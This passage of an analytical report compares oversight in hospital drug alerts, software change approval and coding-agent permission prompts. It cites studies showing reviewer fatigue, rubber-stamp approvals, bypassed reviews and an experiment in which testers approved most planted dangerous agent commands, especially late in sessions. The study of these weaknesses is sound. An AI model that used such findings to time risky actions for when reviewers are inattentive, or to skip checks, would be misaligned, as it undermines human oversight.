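Pharmacists received 1,384 prescriptions this way, and 295 of the reviews (21 per cent) timed out. Pharmacists objected to 221 of the other 1,089, about one in five. If they had objected to the timed-out prescriptions at the same rate, they would have challenged about 60 more. Not all of those reached patients, because 74 of the timed-out prescriptions never went out despite the default approval, perhaps because doctors changed or withdrew them.

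Automatically approving requests when a review times out limits the delay but raises the miss rate. If a share t of reviews time out and the reviewer misses a share m of the dangerous actions in the rest, the combined miss rate is t + (1 − t)m. A reviewer who misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions in completed reviews, and who times out as often as the Shanghai pharmacists did, misses about 29 per cent overall. This assumes that dangerous requests time out no more often than others. If difficult cases take longer to read, the true figure is higher.

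The hospital issued about 7,000 prescriptions a day, so holding each disputed one indefinitely would have kept patients waiting. The same default, approving any request that nobody reviews within 30 seconds, would be much riskier for an agent that works overnight, because every request it made while the reviewer slept would go through. Claude Code avoids this by denying unreviewed actions by default.

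Doctors could also reject a pharmacist's objection by documenting a reason. They rejected 60 objections, and 58 of those prescriptions went out.

### How many overrides are right

For *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025), two pharmacists checked 647 alerts at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, including all those the software classed as severe. Of these 647, 535 were correct, but only 105 mattered for the patient. For example, an alert might correctly warn that two heart drugs together can raise potassium to dangerous levels, even though the patient's potassium was normal. By this standard, a doctor could properly have dismissed about five out of six of the alerts.

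In two other studies, few alerts needed action. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a teaching hospital, where prescribers overrode 88.2 per cent. Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that one alert in eleven justified action before the next regular visit, and that the doctor had not acted in those cases.

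*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, an older audit, is less reassuring. It examined 496 overrides from 2009 to 2011 and found 68.2 per cent appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. The audit covered the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so the typical clinician may well have done better. But the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, so a larger share of the remaining ones deserved attention.

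If most alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides all of them unread will still be right most of the time. A better test of attention is whether doctors treat alerts that matter differently from those that don't. Prescribers in Alabama hardly did, according to Masud and colleagues. They overrode 98.5 per cent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 per cent of the rest. The override rate was 98.9 per cent when the patient had already received the drug and 98.8 per cent when there was no record of it. Doctors told the researchers that they expect such alerts and pick a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the one the software has already selected.

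In 70 per cent of the Alabama alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52 per cent the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital could suppress between 52 and 70 per cent of its allergy alerts. They acknowledge that if doctors override nearly all alerts by habit, an earlier dose shows that someone dismissed an earlier alert, which is weaker evidence of safety than a record that the patient tolerated the drug.

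Acceptance rates are also an unreliable measure of an alert's success. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. When doctors accepted the alert's pre-filled order, they signed it only about a third of the time.

### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

If most alerts are irrelevant, removing them should give doctors more time for the others. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93 per cent of alerts before the hospital removed the irrelevant ones and 86 per cent afterwards. This drop doesn't show that pharmacists read alerts more carefully, because the rate would have fallen even if they hadn't. For example, if 80 of every 100 alerts are useless and staff override all of those and half of the 20 useful ones, the override rate is 90 per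 cent. If the hospital then removes 40 useless alerts, staff override 50 of the remaining 60, and the rate drops to 83 per cent, although they still override half of the useful alerts.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) reports that 55 per cent of the doctors surveyed at a Japanese university hospital said they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them. The hospital removed two kinds of alert, one that identified a drug as powerful and one warning that prescribing seven or more drugs would reduce the hospital's payment. This spared doctors about 13,000 interruptions a month.

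Over the next year, prescriptions for powerful drugs did not rise. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs went up by about half a percentage point, so the alert that doctors disliked had probably been changing a few decisions. The researchers saw no harm to patients from the change. They did not measure whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

A randomised trial in nine Dutch intensive care units gives stronger evidence. Each unit switched, at a randomly assigned time, to software that showed interaction alerts only for drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave high-risk combinations 12 per cent less often after adjustment for other factors. Bell and colleagues also report that patients spent less time in intensive care. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the researchers published lists of which combinations should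 trigger an alert and which need not.

However, only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so the new software added alerts in the other four. The trial shows that a short list of relevant alerts can make prescribing safer, but it does not isolate the effect of removing the other alerts.

Evidence about harm is scarce across this field. Of the 69 studies that Bell and colleagues reviewed, 58 found that alerts improved prescribing, but only about ten measured what happened to patients, and most of the 69 failed the reviewers' quality criteria. A single hospital that sees no harm in the year after removing an alert may have too few patients for a rare injury to show up.

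Choosing which alerts to remove is also hard. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists about 24 frequently overridden interaction alerts and found few that the hospital could safely switch off for everyone. An alert that is useless in cardiology, where staff monitor the heart anyway, may be the only warning a surgeon gets.

Sometimes a hospital can fix an alert instead. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) traced nearly half of all overrides at the Mayo Clinic in the United States to 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. One alert prompted doctors to verify the drugs a patient took at home whenever they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Staff overrode it 99 per cent of the time. Showing it later would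 keep the safeguard and remove most of the interruptions. False alarms in hospitals can therefore cluster, as an agent's false blocks can. Here they clustered around a few bad rules.

### A doctor's own order and an agent's action

The hospital studies don't transfer directly to AI agents, because the doctor who overrides an alert also wrote the order. That doctor has usually examined the patient and had a reason for the drug before the alert appeared, so the order usually reflects a considered decision even if the doctor overrides the alert without reading it. Someone who approves an agent's action without reading it may be allowing something that no person has thought about.

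This makes the same level of inattention more dangerous with agents than with medication alerts. Careful review of an agent's action also takes more work than careful review of an alert, because doctors already know what they intended and only have to consider the objection.

Pharmacists who review doctors' overrides are a closer match, because they judge someone else's decision. How often they intervened varied widely. They made recommendations on 3.2 per cent of overrides in the study of very severe interactions, and objected in a fifth of the answered reviews in Shanghai. But they too were reviewing the work of a qualified professional who had already seen a warning and decided to go ahead.

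The requests also differ. A hospital alert appears because a rule has found a possible problem, whereas a coding agent in a manual mode asks before whole classes of action, most of them harmless. Reviewers of agents may therefore see an even smaller share of requests that deserve a refusal, which would make fatigue worse if uninformative alerts cause it. Records of how developers answer permission prompts test this more directly. But many of an agent's requests are nearly identical, so the remedy that Ancker and colleagues propose for repeats may work better for agents than in medicine. A patient's condition can change between two identical reminders, while a test command that was safe ten minutes ago is often still safe if the agent has not rewritten the tests since.

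## Approval boards and bypassed reviews in software deployment

Software companies required approval for system changes long before AI agents wrote code. Overseeing an agent is more like reviewing a colleague's change than like being a doctor who gets an alert about their own order, because the reviewer is judging someone else's work. Companies also record their changes and the failures that follow, so researchers can study both how often reviewers approve changes and whether approvals prevent harm.

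### How a change reaches production

Suppose a developer at a bank wants the mobile app to show pending payments in a different colour. The developer edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues merge the edit into the shared version. Automated tests check that the app still works, and a colleague reads the edit (peer review). After the merge, someone deploys the new version to production, the live system that customers use.

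Many large companies also require approval before deployment from a change advisory board, whose members usually work outside the developer's team. They consider what could go wrong, whether the timing suits the rest of the business, and how staff would undo the change if it failed. Routine changes often skip the board, major ones usually need its approval, and emergency changes go through a faster approval process.

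The main drawback of an approval board is delay. If the board meets once a week, a change that becomes ready at a random time waits three and a half days on average. If it approves 95 per cent of changes, it rejects one in twenty, so twenty changes wait a total of 70 days for each rejection. That delay is worthwhile if the rejected change would have taken down the payment system, but not if a test would have caught the fault anyway.

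### Slower delivery and no fewer failures

DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA) is a research programme that has surveyed software professionals for more than a decade. It found that teams that needed approval from a board or senior manager outside the team tended to deliver software more slowly. It found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of deployments that need immediate repair.

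In the 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported a similar pattern and concluded that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". Johnston (2021) quotes this conclusion in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, an article about a British regulator's review.

The surveys don't fully support that verdict. Respondents describe how their organisation approves changes and how well its deployments go, and the researchers look for correlations between the two. A correlation can also arise because failures lead companies to set up boards. DORA itself warns that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding heavier approvals.

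If companies with fragile systems are more likely to set up approval boards, a useful board could look useless in a survey. Suppose that 20 per cent of deployments at these companies would fail without a board, and that a board reduces this to 15 per cent. If companies with sturdier systems have no boards and also see 15 per cent fail, a survey would find no difference between the two groups, even though the boards prevent a quarter of the failures that would otherwise occur where they exist.

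Reverse causation is a weaker explanation for the slower delivery, because waiting for a meeting takes time. Old, tangled systems could still account for part of the delay, since they slow development and also make managers want an approval board.

DORA also found support for the hypothesis that heavy approval leads teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and that these releases are more likely to fail. This resembles Bowen's packaging tactic, because a team that needs the board's approval for every release has good reason to put several changes in one request.

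DORA counts failures per deployment, which may explain some of the extra failures. If each change has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a failure, a deployment with one change fails 1 per cent of the time and a deployment with twenty fails 18 per cent of the time, even though the share of faulty changes is the same. But large batches do make failures harder to fix, because engineers have to find which of the twenty changes is to blame and may have to undo all of them in the meantime.

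A brief glitch and a national outage also count equally in the change fail rate. A board that prevented one disaster every ten years might be worth keeping, even though it would hardly affect the average. The surveys are reasonable evidence that outside approval is burdensome and that its benefits are not large enough to be obvious, but they don't show that the benefits are zero.

### Boards that approve almost everything

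*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, uses companies' own records instead of opinions. It covers more than a million production changes that banks, insurers and other financial firms made in 2019, and draws on figures from 23 firms, along with questionnaires and workshops.

About 1.6 per cent of all changes led to an incident, such as an outage or degraded service, compared with 3.8 per cent of the nearly 68,000 major changes. Change advisory boards were a key control on major changes, but they approved over 90 per cent of those they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether the boards provide much assurance and suggested that many act more like "flight control", coordinating who deploys what and when.

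A high approval rate doesn't prove that a board is careless. Suppose developers propose 1,000 major changes, 50 of which would cause an incident. A perfect board would reject those 50 and approve 95 per cent. A board that rejected 50 changes at random would also approve 95 per cent, but would stop only two or three of the bad ones. To tell the boards apart, the firm would have to check how many approved changes caused incidents, which would be none for the perfect board and 5 per cent for the random one.

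Boards can also improve changes without rejecting them. A developer who expects hard questions may test more thoroughly or drop a risky idea before the meeting. A board may ask for a better recovery plan or move a deployment away from payday before approving the change. The records would count each of these cases as an approval.

A board that rejects nothing is harder to defend. The average firm in the FCA's sample made nearly 3,000 major changes in the year, and about 113 of them led to incidents. A board that reviewed all of the changes and rejected none would have approved all 113. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen the faults from the paperwork, but then the board can't be relied on to catch faults of that kind. Lack of time is probably part of the problem. Nearly 3,000 changes a year is about 57 a week, so a board that met for an hour each week would have about a minute for each.

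The higher incident rate among major changes is not evidence against boards, because firms choose which changes to send to the board based on risk. People at the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on complexity and the difficulty of breaking major changes into smaller pieces.

The FCA found that firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had fewer incidents per change than firms with newer ones. This appears to favour formal control, but firms also told the FCA that they revisited their arrangements after failures. New arrangements may therefore be a sign of recent failures, so this correlation calls for the same caution as DORA's.

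### Ways around a review

Emergency changes are the best-measured way of bypassing the normal process. When a system is down, engineers can't wait a week for a meeting, so companies let them shorten some steps. In the FCA's data, emergency changes were 3 to 5 per cent of all changes, but almost 20 per cent at some firms. In an earlier pilot with four firms, the average was 7.5 per cent.

A firm that classes one change in five as an emergency may really have that many emergencies. The FCA found that emergency changes were more common at firms with a lot of old technology, which is more likely to break. Or staff may label ordinary work as urgent to avoid the queue. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations, but a firm could do so by checking whether each emergency change corresponds to a recorded incident or an urgent security flaw.

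Emergency changes caused new incidents 1.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than other changes did. The skipped steps may add little safety, but there are other possible explanations. The FCA points out that an incident is often already open when engineers make an emergency change, so staff may not record a second one if the repair goes wrong. It also suggests that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency. Emergency repairs may also be smaller, and companies may assign them to their most experienced engineers. To find out what the normal steps achieve, a firm would need to compare similar changes that did and did not go through them.

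Other bypasses leave less evidence. Code-hosting services let a team require an approving review before anyone can merge a pull request, but an administrator can often merge without it. Developers also run quick checks on their own computers before committing a change, but they or a coding agent can skip those checks by adding one option to the commit command. There seem to be no public statistics on how often any of this happens, although a company could count most administrator merges from its own logs.

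An emergency route at least leaves a record that someone declared an emergency. DORA recommends making the normal route fast and reliable enough for emergencies, which would remove most of the need for a separate one. A developer would then gain nothing by declaring a false emergency.

### The Swedbank outage

In April 2022, staff at Swedbank, the Swedish banking group with the most customers, changed a central system without any of the required approvals. Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, describes the incident in its decision *Remark and administrative fine* (2023).

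After the European Union adopted new sanctions against Russia in February, Swedbank had to report certain information to the regulator by 27 May. To prepare, staff changed an existing function in a system on which 49 important services depended, including mobile and online banking. They made the change on 28 April, outside the bank's normal maintenance window. The bank's rules required its change advisory board to approve changes made outside that window.

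The board never assessed Swedbank's change. Nobody filed a formal change request, assessed the risks or wrote a recovery plan. The outside supplier that developed the system had earlier expressed at least uncertainty about the change, but Swedbank didn't tell the supplier that it was going ahead. Someone then made a mistake while setting the system's parameters.

That evening, about 1.7 million deposit transactions stopped. Almost 960,000 customers saw wrong balances, many with money apparently missing, and about 160,000 could not make payments. The bank had verified the balances by early on 30 April, but its repairs caused further errors that delayed 2.1 million payments and doubled some customers' cash deposits, so people spent money they did not have. The bank considered the technical errors resolved on 4 May and, a week later, considered the crisis over.

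The board might not have prevented the outage. It might have asked why the supplier was uncertain, or insisted on a different time, but a board of senior staff easily overlooks a detail like a wrong parameter, and the British figures give little reason to expect a refusal. The other missing steps may have mattered more, because a recovery plan can limit the damage from a mistake that every reviewer has missed. Swedbank itself said that skipping the process most likely made the analysis of the incident slower and its effects larger.

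Swedbank argued that its controls were adequate and normally worked well, since it had a written process and several layers of staff and auditors who monitored compliance. The regulator, Finansinspektionen, replied that good procedures are not enough if nothing ensures that people follow them. Employees had been able to assess, approve and carry out a critical change by themselves, and none of the bank's controls caught it. Finansinspektionen fined the bank 850 million kronor, though it accepted that the violation was neither prolonged nor systematic.

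The bank responded by increasing training and developing a system function to make staff follow the process. The second measure addresses the regulator's point more directly, because the system had previously accepted changes even when staff forgot to get approval. If the system refuses any change without a recorded approval, bypassing the process takes deliberate effort and leaves a trace.

The outage shows that a board's approval rate can be irrelevant, because even careful review of every request gives no protection against a change that nobody submits. One outage can't show how risky bypasses are on average, since regulators don't investigate bypasses that go well.

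### More code for the same reviewers

AI tools have made it faster to write code, which leaves more for people to review. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that heavier AI use was associated with higher throughput, meaning that more changes reached production or reached it sooner. Heavier use was also associated with more instability, which combines the change fail rate with the share of deployments that teams made only to repair an incident. A year earlier, DORA had found that heavier use was associated with lower throughput and more instability.

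In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey report from a qualitative analysis of software engineers that the time developers save writing code often goes into checking it. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved before stability, because companies are always under pressure to move faster.

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses activity logs instead of a survey. Faros, which sells software that measures engineering work, analysed two years of data from 22,000 developers at its customers. For each team, it compared the two quarters when use of AI tools was lowest with the two when it was highest.

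| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
| Median wait for a first review | +157% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |
| Monthly incidents | +58% |
| Incidents per merged pull request | +243% |

If the effort of a review grows in proportion to the amount of code, reviewers had about 75 per cent more work, because there were 16 per cent more pull requests and each was 51 per cent larger.

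Even a much smaller increase can cause long delays when reviewers are already busy. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and requests that arrive at random, the average wait is L / (1 − L) times the length of an average review, where L is the load, or the share of the reviewer's time spent on reviews.

| Load | Average wait, in review lengths |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
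| 95% | 19 |

Raising the reviewers' load from 80 to 95 per cent of capacity adds only 19 per cent more work but makes the wait almost five times as long. This is why a partial bypass is tempting. If the team merges about one pull request in six without review, the load falls from 95 to 80 per cent, and the other requests wait only four review lengths. The team gives up a little oversight for a large gain in speed, which it sees immediately.

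The rise in unreviewed merges fits this explanation, but Faros does not give the share of merges that went unreviewed before the rise. A 31 per cent increase could be from 2 to 2.6 per cent or from 40 to 52 per cent. Some of these merges also probably did not bypass a review, because their projects never required one.

The tripling of incidents per merge is more doubtful than the growth of the review queue, which both the larger pull requests and the longer waits support. If monthly incidents rose by 58 per cent and merges per developer by 16 per cent, incidents per merge should have risen by about 36 per cent, unless the number of developers fell sharply. The measures may come from different groups of customers, since Faros included any measure with data from at least six companies. Teams also mostly used more AI later in the period, so other changes over the two years, such as layoffs or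 better recording of incidents, could affect the comparison.

DORA and Faros disagree about which organisations AI puts at risk. DORA describes AI as an amplifier that helps organisations with good engineering practices and worsens the problems of others. Google Cloud's summary of DORA's findings says that more changes lead to instability where teams lack strong automated tests and fast feedback. Faros found the same decline in quality at companies that had strong practices before they adopted AI, and argues that surveys miss it because developers feel more productive. The logs Faros uses avoid that problem, but Faros has a commercial interest in claiming that companies need them.

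Spotify's monthly merged code changes have more than doubled with AI. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company responded with changes to its testing, its monitoring of live systems and its ability to undo faulty releases. These measures don't require a person to approve each change, so they need not take twice as much human time when the number of changes doubles.

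### Extra reviews at Amazon

Amazon has added human review after incidents that involved AI tools, although it disputes how much the tools contributed. In December 2025, an incident involving its coding agent Kiro interrupted a service in Amazon Web Services, its cloud business. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions, which it said could cause trouble with any developer tool, and began requiring peer review for production access.

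In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one in which customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. According to *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

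Amazon said the report of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools was false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

However, Roytburg also cites a note in which Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, promised "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the shop. NDTV, relying on a *Business Insider* report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two reviews for changes to 335 critical systems. These reports are consistent with Amazon's denial if the extra review applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

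Such a rule would arguably make more sense than the one Amazon denied. Engineers could avoid a rule about AI-assisted changes by not mentioning the AI, and a bad change to the payment page does the same harm whether a person or an AI wrote it. Limiting the rule to 335 systems and 90 days also limits the extra work it creates. But a second review takes more of reviewers' time just as AI tools are increasing the amount of code they have to review, so it could lengthen the queue and make engineers more tempted to skip review. Amazon has not published failure rates from before and after the reset, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it helped.

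### Earlier review, smaller changes and the banks' objections

Instead of board approval, DORA recommends checks that happen earlier and take less effort. A colleague reviews each change while the work is still in progress, and the code-hosting service blocks the merge until that review is done. Automated tests run on every change, and monitoring detects faults soon after deployment. Changes that look risky get extra scrutiny. The board stops approving individual changes and instead coordinates teams and improves the process.

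Teams also keep their changes small. A reviewer can understand twenty lines more easily than two thousand, and engineers can undo a small change quickly. But splitting a project into twenty small changes requires twenty approvals instead of one, which raises the chance that at least one will be wrongly refused. Small changes work only if each approval is quick and a refusal is easy to recover from. In peer review, the developer usually fixes the problem and asks again the same day, so developers recover from nearly every false block.

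The FCA's data partly support this approach. Firms with smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures, but modern systems make frequent releases easier and would probably reduce failures anyway. Firms that described more of their development as DevOps, the general name for this approach, had a slightly higher failure rate, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

At the FCA's workshops, financial firms objected that new regulations often require large changes by a fixed date, and that some of these changes are hard to divide. They also said that people still need to check the results of automated tests. Although 84 per cent of the firms used DevOps methods somewhere, only 13 per cent used them for all their software.

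Regulated firms also have to follow rules on separation of duties, which require someone other than the author to approve a change. These rules are meant to stop one person from, say, writing and releasing code that diverts payments to a private account. DORA argues that peer review meets this requirement without a board, provided that the system records who approved what.

That argument is sound for honest mistakes and for a single dishonest employee. It is weaker when teammates regularly approve each other's changes, because each has a reason to approve quickly in the hope of getting quick approvals in return. A reviewer from another team has less of that incentive but also knows less about the code. A bank could ask for a reviewer from another team only on changes that move money or alter access rights, and let teammates approve the rest.

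AI-written code makes it less clear who counts as the second person in a two-person review. If a developer asks an agent for a change and then approves the result, the same person has requested and released the code, and nobody else has read it. Under a strict reading, the developer is the author and a colleague must also approve the change. That keeps the protection against fraud, but it sends every change the agent makes to colleagues whose review queue is already growing. In *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026), DORA's lead argues that companies now have to move beyond bottlenecks such as code review. According to Faros, AI agents already review a quarter of pull requests, but a model's approval may not satisfy a rule written to stop one person from acting alone.

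## Permission prompts in coding agents

Permission prompts are the most literal form of step-by-step oversight, and a coding agent may ask for dozens of approvals in one sitting. The developer has to judge each action before it happens, while the agent waits, whereas a code reviewer sees a finished change and can spend an afternoon on it.

### What a prompt shows and how developers silence it

Before an agent in Claude Code's Manual mode runs a project's tests, the developer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command and a question about whether to proceed. According to Anthropic, the developer can allow the command once, allow it and turn off future prompts for commands that begin the same way, switch to auto mode, or refuse. Approving lets the agent continue at once, while refusing without a comment stops it until the developer gives it new instructions, so approving is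 easier even for someone who has seen few prompts.

When a user turns off future prompts for a shell command (a text command that runs a program), Claude Code saves a standing rule with the project and applies it in every later session there. Approval for file edits lasts only until the session ends.

The risk depends on how much a rule covers. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software that runs agents, compares three kinds of rule. A rule that allows one exact command is the safest, but the agent has to ask again whenever it varies the command. A rule that allows every command with the same beginning saves more prompts, and a rule for a whole tool allows anything the tool can do. For example, a rule for commands that begin with "git log" lets an agent read a project's history, while a rule for all "git" commands also lets it erase unsaved work.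 A rule for commands that begin with "python" lets the agent run any program it writes.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that "always allow" was the most common way to reduce prompts. It judged this option the worst for long-term security because each click expands what the agent is allowed to do without asking.

Developers can also write rules by hand or start a session in bypass mode, which removes nearly all prompts. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that many do:

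- 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
- 62 per cent of users had either used bypass mode or turned off future prompts for a shell command.
- 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Some of these choices are sensible. A developer who stops approving the same test command loses little, and bypass mode is reasonable inside an isolated machine that holds nothing valuable. The handwritten rules are more worrying. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent have rules like the one for "python", which have the same effect. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so between a quarter and a half of users had in effect switched off approval for shell commands.

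The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some of them probably watch the work and step in instead of approving each action. This can catch an agent that is heading the wrong way, but it can't stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

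### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that a rate this high suggests many users are approving them reflexively.

As with approval boards, a high rate is a poor test of attention. Let d be the share of prompts that ask for something dangerous, c the share of those that the user catches, and w the share of all other prompts that the user refuses. Then

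rejection rate = d × c + (1 − d) × w.

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 2.9 per cent of the safe ones. They would approve 97.0 per cent of all prompts if they refused every dangerous one, and 97.1 per cent if they refused none.

The rate therefore depends almost entirely on w, and developers have many reasons to refuse a harmless action. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent works. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or had changed more than they asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Most refusals may therefore be corrections to the work, which give little information about safety.

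The rise in the approval rate from 93 to 97 per cent is harder to dismiss, because standing rules should have lowered the rate as they spread. Suppose a developer refuses 7 of 100 prompts, then writes rules that remove 50 prompts they always approve. The same seven refusals are now 14 per cent of the remaining prompts. In Anthropic's figures, the rejection rate instead fell by more than half. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer things users wanted to refuse. The figures cannot separate these explanations, and they leave out sessions that run without prompts.

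Users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task before starting. This shows that they still care what the agent does. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, users reject a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change. Many of the rejections are probably requests for a second draft, so the gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands overstates the difference in attention.

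### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Researchers can remove the ambiguity by planting a dangerous command themselves. They then know the correct response is to refuse, so the share of people who refuse measures c directly.

Anthropic tested whether people would approve dangerous commands in permission prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a classifier.

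The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a tester as a second reviewer behind the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, or 943 commands in total. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people as well.

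Attention also fell during the session. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change. Annual totals of hospital alerts could not show this effect. The miss rate in the formulas for long tasks should therefore rise with the number of prompts when the reviewer is a person.

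The decline is badly timed because prompts to send code out tend to arrive when the developer has already answered the most questions. In the example of the date-handling library, the last three of the 62 prompts are for recording the change, uploading it and asking a colleague to merge it. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of about two million agent actions in real coding sessions, found the same order. Agents mostly read files at the start of a turn, and their most common final actions are commands that record or upload the result.

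Even at the testers' average catch rate, approval prompts would offer little protection on a long task. In the earlier example, where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer with that rate would reduce the chance of at least one dangerous action going ahead over 1,000 actions from 63 per cent to only 58 per cent.

### How far the experiment carries over

The testers were not working on their own code. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted the study's files, so they may have been more willing to approve it. Paid participants may also want to finish quickly. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Having nothing to lose probably had the larger effect, so developers may well catch more than 13.6 per cent on projects they care about. Even four times that rate, however, would be only 54 per cent.

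Each tester saw only one planted command. A second would have taught them to expect danger, but a test with one cannot show whether everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven or a careful minority catches nearly all the ones they see. If everyone has the same independent chance, having two people check each command instead of one raises the catch rate to 25 per cent. If a careful minority does the catching, a company would do better to find those people and give them the important decisions.

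The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is based on fewer people than the headline result. If testers in the middle of their sessions refused at a rate between those two figures, the overall rate of 13.6 per cent means that at most about 300 testers saw the planted command after 50 prompts, and about 15 of them refused it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to show the planted command. If it didn't, testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing the command may have been faster clickers from the start, in which case part of the decline would come from differences between testers.

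Anthropic also gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands. A catch rate alone favours the stricter reviewer, and one that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. Strictness is unlikely to explain the classifier's result, because its false block rate on Anthropic's internal traffic was low, but that rate was measured on a different set of actions.

Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to want this outcome. Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer who often criticises the security of AI agents, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11 per cent of the commands through. Anthropic had earlier described auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The experiment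 suggests that few people review that carefully, at least in a test environment.

### What developers say about their own attention

Developers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 70 per cent said they pay close attention to permissions. Asked how they handle requests, with more than one answer allowed, 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default.

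These survey answers cannot be checked against behaviour. The respondents also came from professional contacts and online communities, and may be more interested in permissions than most developers. Still, a third of them admitted they had become less careful over time. People rarely overstate a failing like this, so the true share is probably higher.

The interviews help explain the decline. One practitioner who did read the requests called it exhausting. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster way to work. A third had worried about permissions but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Deadlines had a similar effect, since a developer with three hours left to deliver a feature may not read anything until the feature is running.

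In the survey, 76.6 per cent of practitioners said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 56.1 per cent said they would never grant an agent full control of the machine. If they do this, they save their attention for riskier requests, which is reasonable. But in the experiment, most testers approved the planted commands, which were of the kind people say they look out for.

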